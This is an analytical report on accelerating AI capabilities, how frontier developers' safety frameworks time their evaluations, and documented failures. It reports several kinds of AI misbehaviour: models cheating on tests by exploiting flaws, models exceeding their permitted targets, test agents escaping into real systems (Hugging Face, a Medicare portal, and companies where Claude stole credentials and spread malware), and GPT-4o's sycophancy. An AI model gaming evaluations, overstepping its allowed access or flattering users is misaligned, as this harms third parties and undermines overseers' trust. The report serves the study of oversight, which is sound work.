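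From 2019 to 2025, the longest time horizon doubled about every seven months, and the pace rose towards the end of that period (METR, 2026). In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt put the doubling time at about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025 in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that by October 2026, METR's data gave a doubling time of 129 days for the years since 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of 104 to 158 days. At that rate, the horizon grows about 7-fold in a year, compared with about 3.3-fold when it doubles every seven months.

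Epoch AI, a research organisation, examined four other measures of AI progress, including its own Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. It found that progress on several of them had clearly accelerated around the time in 2024 when developers released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Most of the evidence comes from programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks without checkable answers.

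The most recent estimate, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), covers a single developer and drew on unusual access to the company. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic's progress on Epoch AI's index had also roughly doubled. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

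New models have arrived more often than the time horizon has doubled. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5. At one doubling every 129 days, the horizon would grow by about half in that time. Between 4 February and 8 May 2026, METR added six models from three companies to its list, but it still had no figures for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 or Grok 4.3, partly because each evaluation takes at least a week or two.

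Not everyone accepts that these measures reflect useful ability. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared them with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, the time horizons inferred from benchmarks were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's extrapolated trend.

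Naam's comparison is a good reason not to treat the time horizon as a measure of everything AI can do. METR itself expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude between kinds of work. But some of the abilities that worry safety teams are fairly easy to check. For example, an attempt to break into a computer either works or fails, and a model can practise it many times. The figures showing faster progress are probably the better guide for those abilities.

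### A measure that is running out

METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because it has too few tasks that long. It timed humans on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the times for the rest.

In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol but did not consider any of its results a robust measurement. The model often cheated, for example by exploiting a flaw in a test instead of doing the task. eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports that the model's horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted those attempts as failures and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. If horizons double every 129 days, the gap between these figures equals about 19 months of progress.

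METR updated its tests in November 2026 to include much longer tasks and some that require judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities continued to grow exponentially, but models remained weaker at judgement than at coding. The full title of Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also includes the claim that they "are getting harder to measure".

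### How well forecasters have done

Forecasters have erred in both directions. Early in 2025, ryan_greenblatt thought there were reasonably strong arguments for a surge that might have taken the time horizon to eight hours by August. That month, METR added GPT-5 to its list with a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Progress had been somewhat faster than before, but there was no very large jump.

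The opposite happened the following winter. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than 40. Weeks later, METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, up from about five for Opus 4.5. In March, Cotra concluded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the forecast was already much too conservative. If the horizon doubled every 129 days from Opus 4.6's 12 hours, it would pass 24 hours around the middle of the year and reach about 70 by the end.

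Cotra did not take the 12-hour estimate literally, since its confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The results for GPT-5.6 Sol made it impossible to say whether the horizon had passed 24 hours by June. Forecasters also stop learning from their mistakes when a measure becomes this uncertain.

Forecasters made a larger error about how much AI is speeding up AI research. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reported in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR's findings at Anthropic implied AI alone had raised the pace to 1.7 times the historical one. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by then at under 4%. Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had given a 50% chance that AI would surpass the best human AI researchers before 2029. Now all of them expected it in 2027, unless developers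 deliberately slowed down. They published quickly and relied largely on one partly redacted assessment of one company, so the new forecasts could prove as wrong as the old ones.

The first two errors are easier to compare as lengths of time. In August 2025, the gap between eight hours and 2 hours 17 minutes equaled about eight months of progress at that year's pace. Cotra's median was about half a year late if the trend held. Errors of this size hardly matter for a two-month review that starts when a model is ready, but they matter a great deal for protections that take a year to build, such as security strong enough to stop a government from stealing the model. A developer that starts such work a year before the forecast date will have half of it done if the ability arrives six months early.

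### Sudden results in hacking

The UK's AI Security Institute tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practising attacks. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The institute then built harder ranges in consultation with the country's National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest, Zero Energy, had stronger security controls and no planted way in.

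By 1 December, two OpenAI models had solved the Zero Energy cybersecurity test, according to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Both succeeded in every run they completed, whereas the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took just over five hours without human help. The institute had expected the test to remain unsolved "for a lot longer", according to Shanklin's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026).

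The conditions favoured the models. The institute had switched off their cyber safeguards, nobody was actively defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The results therefore don't show what a member of the public could do with the released versions, but specialists who design such tests still misjudged how long one would last.

Steady improvement can take a model from always failing a test to always passing it, which looks like a sudden jump. Suppose an attack takes 30 steps and fails if any one of them fails. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the attack in about 4% of attempts. If its success rate per step rises to 99%, it completes about 74%. Someone who recorded only whether the whole attack worked would see a sudden jump and miss the warning that they could have had from recording how far each attempt got. This may or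 may not be what happened with Zero Energy, but it is a reason for a developer to record partial progress in its own tests, which takes little effort.

Steady improvement could also let AI overcome many obstacles at almost the same time. A famous mathematics problem stays open only while nobody can solve it, so many of the remaining problems could be just beyond the best human mathematicians. AI that improved steadily past that point would solve many of them in a short time. Computer defences may be similarly close in difficulty, because companies build them to stop human attackers. If so, steady growth in AI's hacking ability could make many networks vulnerable within months of each other.

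### Steady growth and surprising abilities

Exponential growth can be predictable. If the time horizon doubles every 129 days, a developer can estimate when it will reach a given length and plan its tests around that estimate. In the simulation's terms, such growth has high velocity and low unpredictability. It would be a reason to add testing capacity, but not to have fewer rules.

The trend also holds when the human completion times are treated as uncertain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data this way, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were much less certain, and one plausible kind of error could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

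Small uncertainties in a growth rate become large ones over time, though. METR's interval of 104 to 158 days for the doubling time implies growth of between 5 and 11 times in one year, and between about 25 and 130 times in two. Equal steps on METR's chart also aren't always equally hard, even where the line is straight. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 models, and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. That makes this part of the chart's early growth a less reliable basis for predicting later growth.

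The main difficulty is that an overall trend is a poor guide to particular abilities. METR found similar exponential trends in several fields, but at very different levels. If two abilities both double every 129 days and one starts 100 times lower, it will reach any given level about two years and four months after the other. A developer that has measured both can foresee this, but one that has measured only the first will be surprised by the second, even though both abilities followed their trends.

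A model's behavior can change as abruptly as its capabilities. OpenAI tested whether models given a difficult or impossible task go beyond the target they have permission to use. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI designed the test and reported the results itself. The change was an improvement, but its size still suggests that a safety team can't assume a new model will misbehave in the same ways as the old one.

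On this evidence, AI progress is fast, fairly regular overall and much less regular in its parts. Given that pattern, the simulation suggests using different amounts of structure for different parts of a safety process. The roles that a young safety team needs to define early could stay fixed, because every model raises the same questions about who does what. A developer could also write detailed procedures for dangers it has already measured several times. For the rest, its specialists would do better with time to explore each model without a script, since a script based on the last model would match the next one little better than chance.

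### When AI does the research

The regular trends may not last, because they arose while people did nearly all AI research. If AI does a growing share of that research, better models will speed up the work that produces still better models, and the doubling time will start to shrink.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for acceleration in AI progress. The company meets it when overall progress is, or looks set to be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause. In early November 2026, Anthropic said in a stock market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) argues from METR's findings that Anthropic has already met it, and that simple extrapolation would lead to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds.

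Compounding is hard to detect early. Suppose one trend keeps doubling every 129 days, while in another each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. After a year, the first has grown about 7 times and the second about 9 times, and both figures fall within METR's current uncertainty range. After two years, the first has grown about 50 times and the second about 240 times. A developer that waited for clear proof of compounding would have little time left to respond.

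Forecasts now vary widely. Lifland and colleagues used several methods to estimate when AI would surpass the best human AI researchers. Their main model, adjusted to match METR's findings, gave a median of February 2027, while their slowest extrapolation gave mid-2028. That gap matters a great deal to a developer with a year of security work left to do.

Automated research would certainly speed up AI progress, but its effect on unpredictability is less clear. AI systems that try far more ideas than people can might discover methods that produce unfamiliar abilities. They might instead refine methods that already work, in which case existing tests would stay relevant and developers would only need to run them more often.

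For now, however, AI seems to speed up the research that creates new abilities more than the work of finding out what those abilities are, such as designing new tests. In METR's November update, models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful.

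## How do AI developers' own rules tie safety work to capability change?

If new abilities arrive faster than developers can examine them, what triggers an examination matters a lot. Frontier safety frameworks use triggers based on dates, training compute, test results or events. These four kinds of trigger work differently when progress accelerates.

### Four kinds of trigger

A calendar trigger starts an assessment after a set number of months. Staff can plan around it, and outsiders can easily check whether the developer kept to it. But when progress speeds up, capabilities change more between assessments. A sudden advance the week after an assessment can also go undetected until the next one.

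Compute triggers start an assessment when training compute has grown by a set multiple. Developers usually count effective compute, which includes the benefit of better methods. If a new method halves the computation needed for a given result, the same amount of computation counts as twice as much effective compute. Assessments therefore become more frequent as progress accelerates, provided that the measure includes that progress. It may not include gains made after the main training run, such as those from fine-tuning a model (training it further on selected material) or giving it new tools.

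A test result is the trigger most closely tied to the danger, and it comes sooner when abilities grow faster. But developers need another trigger to decide when to run the test. A test-based trigger can also miss abilities that no test covers, and it stops working once models pass every available test. Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research had reached that point by August 2026, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Developers also have a reason not to declare a result that would require expensive protections. According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic gave this incentive as one justification for rewriting its policy in 2026.

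A release, a change in who may use a model, or an accident can start an assessment. More frequent releases lead to more assessments, which cause the queue in the opening example. A rule tied to public release misses models that a developer uses only internally, and a rule tied to accidents works only if somebody notices the accident. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests.

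### The arithmetic of a fixed interval

If a measure of capability doubles every D months and a developer checks it every T months, the measure grows by a factor of 2^(T/D) between checks. If D falls, the developer has to shorten T in proportion to keep that factor constant.

| Doubling time (D) | Growth over six months | Growth over three months | Interval with the same growth as six months at D = 7 |
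|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.8-fold | 1.3-fold | 6.0 months |
| 4.2 months (129 days) | 2.7-fold | 1.6-fold | 3.6 months |
| 4 months | 2.8-fold | 1.7-fold | 3.4 months |
| 2 months | 8.0-fold | 2.8-fold | 1.7 months |

The first two rows use the doubling times from METR's data for 2019 to 2025 and for the years since 2023. A developer that was comfortable with six-monthly checks at the older pace would now need one about every three and a half months. If the doubling time fell to two months, the two-month review in the opening example would no longer fit between checks, and the developer would have to shorten it or run several reviews at once.

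The formula accounts for speed but not for unpredictability. METR's range for the recent doubling time, 104 to 158 days, implies growth of anywhere from 2.2-fold to 3.4-fold over six months. The developer therefore also needs a safety buffer between the result that triggers a warning and the level that is actually dangerous. Doubling a model's abilities can be harmless when the model is far below a dangerous level but not when it is just below, which is a reason to check more often as a model gets closer.

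### Anthropic's first rules

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) committed to testing a model for dangerous abilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of training, and every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and tools. It aimed to design the tests to give a warning while a model was still a sixfold increase in effective compute away from becoming dangerous. If a test gave a warning and the required protections were not ready, Anthropic would pause training.

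Suppose a model barely avoids triggering the alarm. By the next round of tests, its effective compute may have grown fourfold, and it can grow only another 1.5 times before it uses up the sixfold buffer. Training can safely continue during those tests only if they finish before that happens.

When progress accelerates, a compute trigger makes tests more frequent but leaves less time for each. In its current policy, Anthropic gives the example of a normal year in which compute and efficiency each triple, so effective compute grows ninefold. At that rate, the fourfold trigger comes every 7.6 months, and the remaining margin lasts about 2.2 months. If one year brought two years' growth, effective compute would grow 81-fold, the trigger would come every 3.8 months, and the margin would last 1.1 months.

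A calendar trigger alone, such as testing every six months, would do worse. Effective compute would grow threefold between tests at the normal pace, well within a sixfold buffer, but ninefold if the pace doubled. The model could then become dangerous and keep improving before anyone tested it.

After a year, Anthropic reviewed how well it had followed these rules. Its latest tests had finished three days late, and some had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. In one area, it had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold buffer because it could not confidently predict buffers with its methods. That last lapse matters most for the arithmetic, since a buffer of unknown size cannot be relied on for protection. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk.

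In October 2024, Anthropic extended the interval between calendar-based checks from three months to six. According to *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, the company said the shorter interval had forced teams to put frequent tests ahead of thorough ones. If capability doubles every seven months, it grows 1.3-fold in three months and 1.8-fold in six. If it doubles every 129 days, it grows 2.7-fold in six months. Keeping growth between checks constant during this period would have required shortening the interval.

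### Quick tests before thorough ones

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last version before the 2026 rewrite, divided testing into two stages. A preliminary assessment first determined whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to go through comprehensive testing. A model met this standard if automated tests in risky fields showed at least a fourfold rise in effective compute, or if six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. Models that didn't meet it needed no further tests unless the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, ordered comprehensive testing anyway.

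Anthropic used calendar time in the six-month condition because it had no more precise way to estimate how much fine-tuning and better prompting had added to a model. But six months of such improvements is a constant amount only if they arrive at a constant rate. If AI helps researchers find twice as many improvements in the same time, twice as many will accumulate before the condition takes effect at six months.

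In the comprehensive stage, Anthropic had to show that a model was unlikely to reach a dangerous threshold. If it couldn't, it had to treat the model as though it already had, so uncertainty led to more protection. Staff also had to forecast whether further training would change the results before the next round. Ideally, they would finish within about a month of the trigger, which is roughly the whole margin that the 2023 rules would leave if progress doubled.

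*Anthropic rewrote its RSP* argues that a commitment to a comprehensive assessment at least every six months would have been better than Anthropic's promise to test models "routinely". Under the rule Anthropic adopted, a new model that restarted the clock might go more than six months without comprehensive tests, depending on how the company counted accumulated improvements.

By early 2026, Anthropic was finding it hard to apply its threshold for models able to do the whole job of a junior Anthropic researcher who works remotely. On 10 February, it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but said that ruling this out was increasingly difficult and required more subjective judgements than it would like. Two weeks later, it replaced the policy that set the threshold.

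### Risk Reports every three to six months

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) no longer contained the fourfold trigger. It separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it recommended for the whole industry. It also dropped the earlier commitment to pause, for reasons that remain in dispute. The main new duty was to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. The report assesses the overall danger from Anthropic's models, whereas a system card describes a particular model around the time of its release. The report also covers protections and the reasons for going ahead.

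Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. Counting version 3.0, five versions took effect within 134 days, compared with four in the 20 months from September 2023 to May 2025. Frequent revision is what Burns and Stalker's account would suggest when conditions keep changing, but it makes it harder for outsiders to know which promises still apply. On 2 December 2026, Anthropic still listed version 3.4, in force since 8 July, as current.

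Under that version, a Risk Report covers every model that is publicly available on a "coverage date" no more than 30 days before publication. It also covers some models that Anthropic uses only internally, which a release trigger would miss. An internal model is included if its risks from misalignment (behaviour that conflicts with what its developers intend) or automated research significantly exceed those of models in an earlier report. At a minimum, this includes any model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

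Anthropic must produce an analysis between reports in two cases. The first is when it publicly releases a model that it considers significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public. The second is when it determines that an internal model poses significantly greater misalignment or automated-research risks. In the second case, it has 30 days from that determination, so a slow determination delays the analysis without breaking the rule.

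If neither event occurs, the public's most recent evidence can be about seven months old by the time the next report appears. With a doubling time of 129 days, the time horizon would grow about threefold over those seven months. The reporting interval is flexible, and shortening it from six months to three would fully offset one doubling in the pace of progress. If the pace doubled again, reports would have to appear every month and a half to keep up. Each report takes considerable work, and the one published in August 2026 runs to 186 pages.

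A shorter interval also wouldn't help against sudden changes. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its own analysis that relevant capabilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale".

### When outsiders have to review a report

Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve each Risk Report and decide how to act on it. They then share it with the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the directors. The board and the trust have to approve a report only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on what other developers are doing. Version 3.4 of the Responsible Scaling Policy requires comprehensive internal feedback, but no longer requires it to come from "separate internal reviewers", as version 3.0 did.

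External review is compulsory when a report covers a "highly capable" model and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that readers couldn't meaningfully judge its conclusions. A model is "highly capable" if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research. The trust can request a review in other cases and, since April 2026, has had the power to approve the reviewers. The trust had not requested a review of the August report when Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* discussed it.

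Anthropic sends the report to reviewers within a week of giving it to the board and the trust, and asks for public comments within 30 days. The company can therefore act before the comments arrive. Anthropic says it may later require reviewers to finish before the board and the trust consider the report.

Reviews have taken place voluntarily. Anthropic's first Risk Report, from February 2026, argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR did not think the report adequately supported that conclusion. METR published the review on 8 May, after the next version of Claude Opus was released.

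The August report led to two more reviews. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, called their work "relatively lightweight". They could draw only on the internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing. The policy's formal review process would be stronger because reviewers could publish anything that is not confidential.

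The other review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), appeared on 5 November. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the early-warning threshold. The review came out 113 days after 15 July, which is nearly one doubling time. An outside review that takes this long can correct a developer's reasoning, but it is too slow to stop a dangerous release.

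### A threshold for the pace itself

Anthropic's threshold for automated research is unusual because it is based on acceleration. In version 3.0, "compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into a single year" could mean doubling either the rate of capability progress or researchers' productivity. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it meant progress, which doesn't necessarily double when productivity does.

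A test of pace has to compare models over time, so the evidence comes late. In its first stock market filing, on 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. A week later it added that this had already occurred in the past, a change that *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) found by comparing the documents. On 10 November, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. As the policy allows, it based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on observations of current ones.

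A developer that acts on expected capabilities doesn't have to wait for evidence that may come too late, but it gives outsiders less to check. Anthropic did not specify which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected. Measurement alone would not have settled whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. The August report put the acceleration at less than twofold, while METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by July. METR's plausible range for October, 1.3 to 3 times, extends from below the threshold to above it.

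The determination may not have made external review compulsory. The review clause applies to a report that covers a model across the threshold, and the day before the determination, Anthropic had said it did not think Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. A company can apparently meet the threshold through its rate of progress even if none of its models counts as "highly capable".

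At this threshold, Anthropic plans to record all critical AI development work and use AI to search the records for threats, carry out ambitious security research, and examine its models' behaviour systematically. It also plans to have outsiders review its Risk Reports on this work. None of these plans shortens the interval between reports, although if the pace doubles, the interval must halve to keep the amount of progress between reports the same. Anthropic can still go beyond what its rules require, and on 30 November it paused general releases of new frontier models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

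### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The other two leading developers also began with numerical compute triggers. In its first Preparedness Framework, a draft from December 2023, OpenAI planned tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. In its first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test at every sixfold increase and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. If effective compute grew ninefold a year, OpenAI's compute trigger would come every 3.8 months, Anthropic's every 7.6 and Google DeepMind's every 9.8. The companies faced similar technology, so the spread suggests that nobody knew how much growth should trigger a test.

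OpenAI's April 2025 revision ties safety work to events and judgement instead. It applies to any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a capability threshold whose risks OpenAI's existing safeguards don't cover. This can be a new frontier model, a much more capable agent, or a change such as letting customers fine-tune a model. A model with "High" capability needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. A growing suite of automated tests is meant to keep up with frequent changes, but the revision sets no fixed interval that an outsider could check.

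OpenAI also has a threshold for the pace of research, much higher than Anthropic's. A model's ability to improve AI is "Critical" if it produces a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for instance in four weeks, and keeps this up for several months. If "several" means three, OpenAI would gain about three generations of progress before meeting this criterion. The ability also counts as "Critical" if there is an earlier sign, an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists.

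In February 2025, Google DeepMind replaced its numerical testing schedule with regular tests, plus extra tests for models that might show an exceptional jump in capability. The tests have an alert threshold, meant to warn that a model could reach a dangerous level before the next round of tests. Google DeepMind said it may test more often, or change the alert threshold, if the rate of progress suggests that its buffer is too small.

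This clause comes closest to matching safety work to the pace of progress. If Google DeepMind tests every six months and capability doubles every seven, the alert should sound when a model reaches 55% of the dangerous level, because capability could grow 1.8-fold before the next test. If the doubling time falls to four months, the company could test every 3.4 months or lower the alert threshold to 35%. Lowering the threshold avoids the extra tests but causes more false alarms. The clause permits such adjustments but does not require them, and it gives no figure for when a buffer has become inadequate.

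In September 2025, Google DeepMind extended its safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly accelerate AI research. Like Anthropic's rule on internal models, this change addresses the risk that a review at public release comes too late when AI does much of the research.

### Timing duties in law

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers that sign its safety chapter must do a full risk assessment before they put one of the most capable models on the European market. The Code also requires them to run lighter tests at trigger points, which they define themselves, for example by time, training compute or stage of development.

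Signatories also have to update their report on a model when they have reason to think the case for its safety no longer holds. They must update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions, such as when the model has not changed. They have between two and fifteen days to make a first report of a serious incident, depending on the harm.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and review it at least once a year. They must also publish a report on each new or substantially modified frontier model by the time they release it. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they specify, they must send the state a summary of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if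 an incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Williams and Freund think the information in Anthropic's Risk Reports is broadly consistent with what developers must report under both SB 53 and the Code.

Legal deadlines are minimums, so a developer can do more as progress accelerates. But the deadlines stay fixed until lawmakers or officials change them, which usually takes longer than the few weeks between some of Anthropic's revisions. SB 53 also uses training compute to decide who is covered, with a threshold of 10^26 operations for a frontier model, and its strictest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. If better methods let a developer reach dangerous abilities with less compute, its model may fall outside the law.

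### How much the frameworks leave to judgement

Some of the policies in METR's comparison don't cover the timing of tests. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries, and the scores ranged from 8% to 35%. The developers generally failed to set numerical limits on acceptable risk, to name capability levels at which they would stop development, or to search systematically for unknown risks. Without a numerical limit on the acceptable chance of overshooting, it is hard to say how large a safety buffer should be.

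These scores measure published text, so a careful developer with a vague policy would score badly, while a developer that ignores its excellent policy would score well. The criteria also come from industries with more experience of accidents, so a low score may partly reflect that AI safety is a young field. But outsiders usually have little besides the text to judge by, and if a policy is vague, they can't tell when a developer has departed from it.

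Williams and Freund had a mixed view of version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. They valued the Risk Reports, especially for covering internal models, and preferred a company to be honest about its limits rather than make promises it would not keep. They objected that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to withhold from the public. They suggested that it could have made inexpensive firm commitments, such as a minimum number of safety staff or board approval before releasing models above a certain level.

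*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) is the harshest assessment. It examined which actions the framework demands, requests, encourages or merely allows. It found that the framework requests evaluation of only a small minority of AI risks, encourages OpenAI to deploy systems with "Medium" capabilities for causing severe harm, and allows OpenAI's chief executive to deploy more dangerous ones.

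The paper's title sets a demanding standard, since a company may follow a policy that leaves it free to do otherwise. OpenAI's framework sets out safeguards for "High" and "Critical" models. The criticism is that the company's leadership makes the final decision and no outside body can overrule it under the framework. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer have similar discretion in most cases. This discretion lets a developer tighten its safety process within days when progress accelerates, without waiting for a policy revision, but it also lets the same people relax the process just as fast when a competitor is about to release a better model.

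## What does too little preparation cost?

A developer that prepares too little can fail to foresee a danger, foresee it but not test for it before release, or find it and have no response ready. Each failure needs a different remedy, and each has at least one documented case from 2025 or 2026. None of these cases was a catastrophe, and most of what is known about them comes from the developers themselves.

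### Practice attacks on real companies

Like the AI Security Institute, developers test models' hacking ability on simulated networks, most of which are supposed to have no internet connection. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from such a test and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then searched 141,006 runs of its own tests and found six in which its model, Claude, had entered the real systems of three organisations.

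Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) traces them to a misunderstanding with the outside firm that built the tests. Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but it did. In one incident, Claude took credentials from a real company and got into a database holding several hundred rows of its data. In another, malicious software Claude had published ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. The two organisations Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed anything. A later search found a fourth incident from January, so the problem had gone undetected for about half a year.

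Anthropic wrote in September that its pre-release testing "did not anticipate" the incidents. It had never tried an exercise that gave mixed signs of being real and had no solution within its permitted scope. Anthropic had already reported milder forms of the two behaviours it blamed, recklessness in pursuit of a task and a bias towards evidence that justified carrying on, but it had not foreseen what they could lead to in a test that was accidentally connected to the internet.

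The most obvious missing step was to check the connection before each test, which is a small job. Nobody did it, even though Anthropic had begun a company-wide push on security in April, moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy and pausing most new product features. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that this work missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties, so that part of the company's operations had very little preparation.

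Published policies have a similar gap. Stelling and colleagues found that most of them barely commit the developer to looking for unknown risks. A developer that follows such a policy can work hard on every listed danger and still have nobody looking for others.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April and finished about a day later. OpenAI did not estimate how many people the update had harmed, but it acknowledged the risks of emotional over-reliance and harm to mental health.

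According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and the company's published rules for model behaviour discouraged it. Researchers were also studying related problems such as emotional reliance. But none of this work had produced a test that a model had to pass before launch.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One of them trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened the main training signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Its automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed their doubts against the favourable numbers and launched the update.

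The testers had doubts but could not block the launch. OpenAI's safety tests could stop a release, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users. The company used its tests of other misbehaviour mainly to track progress. It has since promised to treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is only qualitative. More testers or a longer test period might have produced stronger warnings, but OpenAI could have overruled those too under its old process.

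The company had also expected the update to be fairly subtle. One weakness of any trigger based on how large a change seems is that staff have to judge the change's size before they have tested it.

### Warnings without a plan

OpenAI had warnings before the Hugging Face breach. In late May, an internal team noticed that models in testing were reaching the open internet (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*). On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised another alert, but on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. In early July, the models caused an outage in one of OpenAI's internal systems.

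The main attack began on 8 July, eleven days after the alert. OpenAI's agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether its own data was affected. Three days later, OpenAI found evidence that its agents were responsible.

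OpenAI concluded that, with hindsight, some of the early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In June, the evaluation continued because nobody stopped it. OpenAI staff will now receive an alert within 30 minutes of a problem being detected, and work will pause automatically if nobody resolves it, according to CyberScoop.

OpenAI was also slow to tell the victim of another breach. On 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent asked to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It retrieved some non-public data, though OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what happened next.

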